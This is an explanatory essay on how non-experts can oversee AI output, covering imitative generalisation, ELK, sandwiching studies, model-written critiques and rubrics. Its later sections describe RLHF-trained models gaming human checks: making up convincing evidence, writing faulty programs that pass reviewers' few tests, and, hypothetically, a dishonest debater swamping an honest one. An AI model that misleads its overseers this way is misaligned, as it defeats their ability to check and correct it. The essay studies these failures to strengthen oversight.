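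Neural networks are usually reliable on questions from the same pool as their training questions, and much less reliable on questions that differ from them. In the last step, the model's training questions and the questions it answers come from the same pool, because the labelled sample is drawn from the new cases. People using the guide do the riskier work of generalizing from the old cases to the new ones.

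This arrangement also limits what the model can achieve. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) explains that the model's performance depends on the people it imitates, who work from information they can understand. The proposal therefore depends on how accurate non-experts can become with the help of a guide.

The program looks for the guide with the highest score:

score(z) = log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

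Here *x* is a case and *y* is its known answer. The likelihood, P(y | x, z), is the probability that a person who took the guide *z* as true would assign to the correct answer. The program sums (Σ) the logarithms of these probabilities over all the known cases. The prior is how probable a person would consider the guide before seeing how well it fits the cases. By Bayes' rule, the highest-scoring guide is the one that people would find most probable if they could study all the known cases themselves.

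### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the procedure with pictures of dogs. The labellers are familiar with dogs but don't know the breeds, and no breed guide exists. They have labelled pictures in which every husky stands on snow, but some huskies in the new pictures stand on grass.

A neural network trained on the labelled pictures might learn that a picture with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. That rule works as well as a description of the dog on those pictures, but it fails for a husky on grass. Even people who had never heard of huskies would find the rule absurd, because they know a dog's breed doesn't depend on where it is standing.

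Some invented numbers show how the score uses that knowledge. Suppose there are 100 labelled pictures. People give the description of the dog a prior of one in a thousand and the snow rule a prior of one in a million. With either guide, they give the correct label a probability of 80% on every picture. Using natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Guide | Log prior | Sum of log likelihoods | Score |
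|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | −6.9 | −22.3 | −29.2 |
| A husky is whatever stands on snow | −13.8 | −22.3 | −36.1 |

The two guides fit the pictures equally well, so the choice between them depends on the prior, which favors the guide that describes the dog. People who use that guide will probably label a husky on grass correctly.

But snow is easier to spot than a likeness to a wolf. If readers of the snow rule gave the correct label a probability of 95%, its likelihood term would rise to −5.1 and its score to −18.9, and the absurd guide would win. The prior enters the score only once, whereas every picture adds to the likelihood term, so a large set of pictures can outweigh people's common sense about dogs. Including a few cases that break the pattern can fix this, provided such pictures are available. If three of the 100 pictures showed huskies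 on grass, and readers of the snow rule gave each of them only a 1% chance of being a husky, the rule's score would fall to −32.6 and it would lose again.

Barnes admits that the example isn't realistic. Breed guides already exist, and without one the labellers could study the pictures and make their own notes. The procedure is worth using only when the data are too complicated for people to make such notes themselves.

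### What may not fit into words

Barnes sees the form of the guide as a core difficulty. She thinks explaining in words how to recognise a breed is probably much harder than showing examples. People who look for features they can name may also do worse than people who recognise a dog without thinking about it. Hawthorne's trial in Cameroon supports her view, since botanists did far better than residents who had the same guides.

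Barnes replies by suggesting pictures, such as a diagram of each breed's main characteristics. Photographs have helped users of identification keys, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves seem to have learned something without written explanation. But people are very good at taking in visual information, and Barnes is much less sure how anyone would help them understand instructions about protein folding.

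A guide containing everything a vision model has learned would also be extremely long. Barnes hopes other models could help people use it. In amplification, a person splits a question into smaller ones and gives them to AI assistants. In debate, two models argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and each cites the passages that support its case. A labeller looking at one dog would then need only the passages about similar dogs. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to being allowed a few hours with Wikipedia before answering a question.

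A long guide's plausibility is harder to judge than a short one's, because the prior covers the whole text. If a guide makes 1,000 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is about 0.00004. Real claims depend on one another, and people can keep track of only a few at a time. Suppose a guide includes the claims that breed A is larger than breed B, B is larger than C, and C is larger than A. Any two of these can be true together, but all three can't, so a reader who checked them in pairs would miss the contradiction.

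Models could also help with this by debating in front of people which parts of the guide are unreasonable. But Barnes said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that a dishonest model might make so many confusing claims that its honest opponent couldn't tell which one was false. She added that nobody had firmly established this by experiment.

People can also misjudge short guides. Towler's novices relied mainly on the eyes and the shape of the face, so they might well have found a guide to those features more plausible than one to ears and freckles. Testing guides on known cases can reveal that mistake, because people with the wrong guide label more faces incorrectly. Known cases can't reveal the flaw in the snow rule, but people can notice that the rule is implausible. A guide that sounds sensible and fits every known case but is wrong about new ones is dangerous because it passes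 both checks.

### A network with notes

Barnes also suggests replacing most of the text with a neural network that has written notes on its parts. For example, one part might be labelled as detecting dog ears and another as detecting fur. The search would adjust the network and the notes together, and score them the same way it scores a text.

She illustrates the advantage with a blind labeller. If he had only a text, he would have to go through the picture pixel by pixel and calculate where the edges were. With the annotated network, he could find out that it had detected pointy ears, a tail and a fluffy coat, and combine these cues to conclude that the dog was a husky. He wouldn't need to know how the network detects an ear.

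The notes may be wrong, however. If a note described a boat detector as an ear detector, people would mislabel dogs in the known pictures, which would expose the mistake. But people would still label every known picture correctly if a note described a snow detector as a husky detector. To catch that mistake, they would have to notice that the network was identifying huskies without using ears, tail or fur.

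In the interview, Barnes raised an even simpler way for the search to go wrong. A guide could be a single instruction to copy whatever a large neural network answers. It would fit the known cases perfectly, but people would still be trusting a network they don't understand. People would need to give this guide a low prior, and the search would need to find a better one that they could follow. Barnes didn't know how to make that happen, and said no version she had in mind seemed likely to work as it stood.

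### Differences from a field guide, and the remaining checks

Field guides have advantages that a guide written by an AI model may lack. A bird guide's author gains nothing if a reader mistakes a wren for a robin. Other experts can review the guide, and its author has usually seen the species that readers will meet. McKibben and Frey could test their chipmunk key against museum specimens and live-trapped animals.

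If a model is trained to win approval and writes both a computer program and the instructions for reviewing it, the instructions may direct reviewers towards the program's strengths. This could happen whether or not the model has anything like an intention to deceive. Barnes's procedure gives some protection because it scores guides by how well people reproduce known answers, not by how often they approve. A developer who simply asks a model for instructions doesn't have that protection.

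The developer can still test the guide on held-out cases, meaning cases with known answers that weren't used to write it. For example, she could give reviewers some programs with known flaws and count how many they approve. This would expose a guide that makes reviewers too lenient in general, but probably not one that misleads them about something rare. If a guide misleads reviewers in one case in 1,000, a test of 300 random cases has a 74% chance of including none of them (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74).

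She could also have several independent models write guides and compare the verdicts that people reach with each. But models that learned from similar data may share a blind spot, and then their guides will agree and still be wrong. A difference between two guides is also weak evidence that either model is slanting the result. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, studied short lists of principles that language models wrote to explain people's choices between pairs of answers. Verdicts based on different models' lists agreed 73% of the time, but those based on the same model's lists agreed only 81% of the time.

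When no expert can do the task, there is no benchmark, so nobody can calculate what share of the gap a guide has closed. Sometimes an experiment can provide the answer instead, or people can wait to see whether a forecast comes true. These checks fail when the result takes too long to arrive, when a wrong decision would do serious harm before anyone found out, or when people can observe only whether things look fine.

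Developers can also get known answers from a trusted person who creates the problem herself. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report by Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), explores this with an imaginary vault in which an AI system guards a diamond. Someone who tampers with the vault's camera knows what happened even if the video fools the people watching it, so developers can use her cases to test the watchers and any guide they use. But she can only play tricks that a person can think of, and the AI system might exploit a physical effect that no person understands.

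Held-out cases also share the gaps in the data they come from. If every labelled husky stands on snow, so does every husky the developer sets aside for the test. She can do better by holding out a whole kind of case, for instance by choosing the guide with winter photographs and testing it on summer ones. This works only if someone already has answers for that kind of case. Otherwise she has to rely on people's sense of what is plausible, or tell them to leave unfamiliar cases undecided, as the chipmunk researchers did with more than half of their photographs. But people may not notice that a case is unfamiliar, especially if the guide gives a confident answer.

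### What became of the proposal

Christiano grew more doubtful about the form of the guide. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, he wrote about a year after his first post that the guide would probably have to reflect the structure of the neural network itself. In 2022 Geoffrey Irving, another researcher who worked on the idea, thought the guide would likely end up being the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If they are right, people would need tools for understanding neural networks more than a well-written text.

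ARC raised a different objection in its report. It first considered having AI assistants speed up ordinary science so that people would come to understand whatever the vault's AI system had learned. But training a network to predict well may take far less computing power than producing an explanation people can follow. For instance, a model that predicts how a protein folds may take much less computing power to train than one that can also explain why it folds that way. Imitative generalisation might avoid this problem because it searches directly for the change in people's beliefs that would most improve their predictions.

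ARC then assumed that the technical difficulties could be overcome and still found a case where the method would fail. The beliefs that give the best predictions may not refer to the things people care about. Someone who adopted them might predict every frame of the vault's video without being able to tell whether the diamond was still there. ARC calls this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things someone uses to describe the world. Similarly, a guide might predict the colour of every pixel in a picture of a dog without ever mentioning a dog.

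The objection has limited force because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was looking for a method that would work even in the worst case, and it did not show that such a mismatch is likely. ARC still thought imitative generalisation might be useful in combination with other methods, but it was unsure whether anyone could get it to work in practice. It later offered prizes for new ideas about the wider problem of getting models to reveal what they have learned. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

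Some later researchers have tried to do without a guide. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. Probes, which are simple programs that extract an answer from a model's internal activity, could usually recover what the model had learned, especially from its middle layers. A probe may give an overseer the right answer without teaching her anything she could use to check it.

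### Rubrics as a partial version

No published experiment seems to have run the whole procedure with human readers. Liu's rules for spotting AI-written stories came fairly close, since a model tested them on labelled examples before people used them. Another similar method is the model-written rubric, a list of criteria, often weighted, that a person or a model uses to score an answer.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for writing such criteria from data. It starts with pairs of answers, each marked with the one someone preferred. A language model proposes principles that might explain the choices, and a program groups similar ones together. The method then tests how well each principle helps a model reproduce the recorded choices, and keeps those that do well. The result is a short list, called a constitution, that people can read and edit.

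The test resembles the likelihood term in Barnes's score, because both reward a text that helps its reader reproduce known labels. But the reader in this test is a model, so a principle that passes may still be unclear to a person. The method also has no term for plausibility. If the preferred answers in the data were all long, a principle favouring length could pass, much as the snow rule could. People can remove absurd principles from the list, but the search doesn't use their judgment.

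The labels also differ, because a dog's breed is a fact, whereas a preference records only which answer somebody liked. If people in the data preferred answers that merely looked good, the best principles by this measure will reproduce that mistake. The method can therefore help explain what people reward, but it can't by itself give an overseer knowledge that the people who made the choices lacked.

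A list of principles also leaves open how to combine them. One answer may be clearer and the other more accurate, and the list may not settle which matters more. Clifford and colleagues applied the same principles in two ways, by asking a language model for an overall judgment and by taking a majority vote among the principles. The two methods chose the same answer only 73% of the time. If each picks the first answer in a pair about half the time, that is a kappa of roughly 0.46:

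(0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46

Clinical decision rules avoid this problem by specifying how to combine the findings. A rubric writer could likewise set weights and a pass mark, and test them together with the criteria on cases not used to write the rubric.

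## Experiments on non-experts judging AI output with model-written help

Researchers can test how well overseers judge AI output before models take on tasks that no expert can check. They can choose a task that experts already do well, have non-experts supervise a model on it without the experts' help, and then have the experts mark the results. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021 in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and the experts.

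### How sandwiching works

One of Cotra's examples is medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any doctor could read, but also on outdated studies and much amateur opinion. The non-experts have to get only sound advice from it. They might ask each question in several ways and accept an answer only if it stays the same and comes with consistent evidence. When they think they have succeeded, doctors check the advice.

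Until then, the non-experts may not use anything from experts, including existing texts, so a nurse could not use the Canadian C-Spine Rule. This is because people overseeing a model more capable than any expert would have no expert-written rule to follow. They could still use whatever the model writes, so sandwiching could also test the kind of guide Barnes describes.

### Ten people and a chatbot

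Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version in which the only help was a conversation with a chatbot. In one test, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to professional level. In the other, they had five minutes to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

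Ten people took part, five on each test, and none could search the web. Each answered 100 questions with the chatbot and then a different 100 without it. The researchers left out one person from each test because they did too well without the chatbot.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
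| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the chatbot, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Expert benchmark | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The chatbot closed a little over half of the gap on the exam questions and nearly two thirds on the story questions:

(75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2) ≈ 0.55

(76.8 − 48.6) / (93.5 − 48.6) ≈ 0.63

These fractions are rough because no experts took part. The 90% is an earlier guess at what a committee of specialists would score on the exam. The 93.5% comes from people who answered the story questions with no time limit, so the "non-experts" on those questions were short of time rather than expertise.

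People using Bowman's chatbot scored about ten points higher than the chatbot did alone with its best prompting method, so they were doing more than copying it. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, novices with models usually did worse than the best model alone. Bowman's chatbot could supply many facts but was poor at combining them, which left people something to contribute. Participants learned to trust it on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked whether each option was true or false, starting a new conversation each time, and looked for contradictions. On the story questions, a good method was to ask for a quotation and find it in the text.

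The two people the researchers left out had scored 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the story questions without help. The researchers had a reason to drop them, since sandwiching requires participants who lack something the model can supply. But the results can't show whether the chatbot would have failed to help these two or even made them less accurate.

Participants also saw the correct answer after every question. This seems to have taught them little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the questions. But the feedback showed them whether their method was reliable, which a real overseer would have to decide for themselves.

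### Confidence and accuracy

The chatbot made people more confident as well as more accurate. On the exam questions, average confidence rose by 26 points, from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose by 18 points, so people went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. On the story questions, they had been far too cautious, and the chatbot brought their confidence (75%) close to their accuracy (77%).

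Even when the participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, the answer was correct only 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% of the time on the story questions. The participants sometimes accepted a false statement because the chatbot made it sound plausible and they knew too little to check it. Anyone who trained a model on these answers, and relied most on the most confident ones, would be teaching it a wrong answer for nearly one in five of those exam questions.

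### Critiques

Like the clinicians at Penda Health, an overseer who gets a written critique doesn't have to ask for help, because a model has already read the work and listed possible faults.

Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to criticise summaries of stories and articles. Paid labellers then looked for flaws in the summaries. Some saw eight of the model's critiques with each summary, while a control group saw none. On model-written summaries, labellers with critiques found 50% more flaws than the control group, according to OpenAI. They took about the same time and gave the summaries lower ratings.

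Neither result proves that the labellers judged better. A labeller who accepted every complaint would also report more flaws and give lower ratings. Labellers with help based most of their criticisms on the model's, and they edited only 15.3% of those they used. Minor criticisms increased the most, though serious ones increased too. People had deliberately put important but subtle flaws in some of the summaries. The critiques also led labellers to report more flaws in these summaries, which is better evidence that some of the extra flaws were real.

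Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to computer code. In one example from OpenAI, a program was supposed to open files only in a certain folder, so it checked whether the file's path began with that folder's name. The critic model pointed out that a user could get round the check by giving another folder a name that began the same way.

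The model found more bugs than contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also found errors in hundreds of answers that ChatGPT's trainers had rated flawless. But it reported bugs that did not exist, which might lead an overseer to reject a good program. Contractors who worked with the model found about as many bugs as the model did alone and invented fewer.

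The contractors therefore helped by removing false alarms. Other trainers preferred critiques written by a person with the model over those written by a person alone more than 60% of the time. This figure measures agreement, and trainers may have preferred a critique because it was correct or because it was longer and looked more thorough. The contractors also had experience reviewing code, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a critique would affect the judgment of someone who can't program.

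### Checking facts with a search assistant

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, gives clearer evidence about accuracy because it had a reference label for every case. High-quality human raters had already marked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers then recruited people online, without selecting them for fact-checking skill, to judge the same sentences.

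Working alone with a search engine, the participants were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. Given a sentence such as "The bridge opened in 1932 and was then the longest in the world", it would separate the two claims, search for evidence on each, pick out quotations, explain what they implied and give a verdict.

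The fact-checker was much less accurate when its confidence was low. The researchers measured confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and checking how much the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time, while people's majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts on those sentences and the fact-checker's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. That figure is probably a little high, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off from those that worked best on the same sentences.

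Next, they tested whether the fact-checker could help people with the sentences it found hard. One group of raters had no help. Nine other groups saw different parts of its output, with warnings that it might mislead them. In one of the nine, raters saw a one-round debate, with a case that the sentence was accurate beside a case that it was not. The table shows some of the results for the 280 hard sentences:

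| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |
| A debate | No significant change | No significant change |

Raters who saw the reasoning and the verdict did best when the AI was right, but they also accepted its mistakes, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, had warned that raters may defer to an answer that comes with a persuasive explanation. The debate neither helped nor harmed raters' accuracy, perhaps because they ignored it.

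Only search results with quotations improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. If the reference labels count as expert accuracy, they closed about an eighth of the gap:

(73.3 − 69.3) / (100 − 69.3) ≈ 0.13

Bowman's participants had discovered this themselves when they asked the chatbot for quotations they could look up. A quotation from a web page can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Of the three parts of a task, the best assistant helped people with finding and reading the cues and left the combining to them. The decision rules for ankles and necks do the opposite. But researchers had tested those rules on thousands of patients, whereas this AI's conclusions about the hard sentences were wrong four times in ten.

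### Help that stops helping

The fact-checker combined with people who saw quotations reached 91.3% when more raters judged each sentence and the majority vote decided. Jain and colleagues compare this with the earlier 89.3% for people without help. But some raters had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may account for part of the two-point gain.

Practice seems to matter. In a later round with the same pool of people, raters without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% at the start, though the less able raters may also have dropped out. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and the full output, with verdict and confidence, now made raters less accurate. Better raters make fewer mistakes that the AI can correct, and wrong output can mislead them on more sentences they would otherwise have judged correctly.

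An organisation that tests an assistant on new recruits could therefore keep using it long after it has started to do harm. This risk was much lower with the chicken sexers' sheet and the malaria poster, because they did not include an answer for the specific case being judged.

### How a rubric works

A rubric works much like a clinical decision rule, because an overseer who can't judge an answer as a whole may still be able to judge whether it meets each criterion.

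Suppose a model has to say whether a woman with a twisted ankle needs an X-ray. She can take four steps with a limp, and it doesn't hurt when a nurse presses the four places that the Ottawa ankle rules specify. An invented rubric, applied to an invented answer, might look like this:

| Criterion | Points available | What the answer contains | Points given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes that she does not need an X-ray | None, but the answer fails without it | The right conclusion | Passes |
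| Explains that four limping steps count as walking | 4 | A correct explanation | 4 |
| Names all four places to press | 3 | Three of the four | 0 |
| Says when she should come back | 3 | Advice to return if the pain gets worse | 3 |

The answer scores 7 out of 10. It would score 67% if the rubric's writer had weighted the last three criteria equally, and 92.5% if the grader could give part marks for three of the four places. The score therefore means little to anyone who doesn't know how the rubric's writer settled such details.

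Physics researchers now use rubrics of both kinds. A grading prompt in *PhysMaster* (2025) instructs a language model to mark each item as satisfied or not and to weight the items equally unless the rubric specifies other weights. The model must use the rubric as its only standard of correctness, but accept a different derivation if it is scientifically equivalent. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) uses both weighted and blocking criteria. The blocking criteria work like the first row of the table above.

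*FrontierPhysics* also reports using the rubrics to score work by the experts who set the tasks, a test that few rubric writers attempt. The experts had supplied a paper or report of their own for 33 tasks. Most that received a weighted score got 100%, but one original paper got 50% and a reference for another task got 81.58%. A third earned every weighted point but failed because it met only two of the three blocking criteria. A published paper may not have set out to do everything the task requires, which could explain some of these results. Even so, an overseer who followed these rubrics would have marked down some of the experts' own work.

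An AI model can draft a rubric in seconds, and an overseer who lacks the expertise to write one may have no other source. Untested model-written guidance did poorly in *SkillsBench* and in Liu's experiments, so such a rubric should probably be tested before anyone relies on it. A fair test would compare it with an expert's rubric. Experts would first grade a set of answers without any rubric, and non-experts would then grade the same answers, some using the expert's rubric and others the model's. The better rubric would be the one that brought the non-experts' grades closer to the experts' grades.

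### Learning to pass the test

A rubric is harder to get right when developers train a model on its scores, because training rewards whatever raises the score, and an answer can meet the wording of a criterion without having the quality its writer intended. In the ankle example, the model could gain three points by always listing the four places to press, whether or not it used them to reach its conclusion.

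Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, noticed that people who review a program usually try it on two or three simple inputs. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's ratings or on a program that predicts them.) The researchers imitated such reviewers with a very short list of criteria. They rewarded a model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests available for each problem. This reward correlated more strongly with human verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

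Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge each program. After the model was trained, they approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. Its faulty programs now tended to pass all the tests the students wrote. In one case, a faulty program from the trained model passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt was also faulty but passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained model's faulty programs were also more tangled, so students depended more on the few tests they wrote.

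### Arguments that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues also trained a model to answer questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. They trained one version with rewards from a program that predicted how people would judge such arguments, and another with rewards from a program that predicted the preferences of chatbot users in general. The argument is model-written guidance on where the overseer should look and what to conclude. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes and access to the story to decide which answer was right.

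| | Stories, reward from judgments of arguments | Stories, reward from general preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judges' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Judges' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges approved, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers that judges approved, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

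With the first kind of reward, judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. They spent the full three minutes on the story questions and slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, so carelessness doesn't explain the results. On the story questions, they also became more likely to feel certain that a wrong answer was right.

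Both the trained and the untrained model made up evidence. The untrained model often made up irrelevant evidence, and sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. The trained model kept to one side and made up better evidence. In an argument about academic journals, it made up a passage full of statistics, and a judge cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

### How far to trust that result

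The human judgments in this experiment are real, but the training that produced the arguments had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model received only the beginning of each story during training, which in 86–88% of cases was too little to answer the question. The program that scored its arguments did not receive the story at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the best it could do was make its answers convincing.

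When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the new model with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the improvement evidently came from access to the full stories. Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that the limits on information were deliberate, because real judges can't read everything either, but the Wen team's original paper doesn't mention the limits.

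The new runs covered one of the three versions of the experiment, and Chandna and colleagues did not have people judge the results. They found a milder version of the problem in the programming experiment, where the problem description exceeded the model's length limit about a third of the time, but they did not repeat that training. So the experiment still shows that people approve more wrong answers when a model has learned to please a judge who can't tell right answers from wrong ones, but it gives a poor estimate of how often ordinary training has this effect.

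*Machine Bullshit* (2025), which compared a model's answers before and after RLHF, had results consistent with Wen's. The share of answers with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%, so the training would have looked like a success by that measure alone. But in a marketplace scenario, the model's answers also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements) after the training.

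Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were actually correct. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Developers with a reliable answer key can therefore avoid much of the problem, at least on questions the key covers.

### When the expert answer key is wrong

Even expert answer keys contain mistakes. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer that was hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and other physicists much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 of them right.

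The model's first score was lower because the researchers had marked it wrong on several more problems. When they went back to the experts who wrote those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts fixed these errors, the model's answers matched the corrected solutions in every case. An overseer who trusted the original key would have rejected correct work, and a developer who trained the model on those verdicts would have taught it the experts' mistakes.

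Some answer keys are much worse. The physicist John Sous and his colleagues recruited faculty and graduate researchers at Yale to audit physics tests, as he describes in *Is Physics Dead?* (2026), and *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) gives the full results. One test was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions by experts. A model's answers to 98 of 202 questions had been marked wrong against the key. The auditors attributed 86 of these to errors in the test, four to errors by the automatic grader, and only eight to the model. When they removed the 86 faulty questions, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47% to 79%. In another test, on the physics of solids and liquids, they found errors in 30 of 50 questions.

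The corrected scores may be somewhat too high. Removing questions that a model has failed will raise its score even if the key is perfect. If the auditors looked only at rejected answers, they would also have missed any question where the model and the key made the same mistake. The same applies to the several answers that Chandra's team reconsidered. Some experts in that study had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

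Errors in the key can also distort the share of the gap that an aid closes. Take the invented aid from the start, which raised non-experts from 60% to 80% and so closed two thirds of the gap to experts, who scored 90%. Now suppose that every question has two possible answers, that one expert's answers serve as the key, and that her mistakes are unrelated to the non-experts'. A non-expert matches the key when both are right or both are wrong:

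without the aid: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

with the aid: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The expert matches her own key every time, so she scores 100%. The aid now seems to have closed only 38% of the gap:

(0.74 − 0.58) / (1.00 − 0.58) ≈ 0.38

If the aid had also taught people the expert's mistakes, they would instead have looked more accurate than they were.

In sandwiching, the experts' verdict is meant to be final, but on calculations like those in *TheoPhysEval*, the best models are now about as accurate as the specialists. The specialists were still useful as judges because they found their own errors when a conflicting answer prompted them to recheck, much as OpenAI's contractors could reject bugs the critic model had invented. A non-expert given the same answer and answer key would have seen that they disagreed, but not which was wrong.
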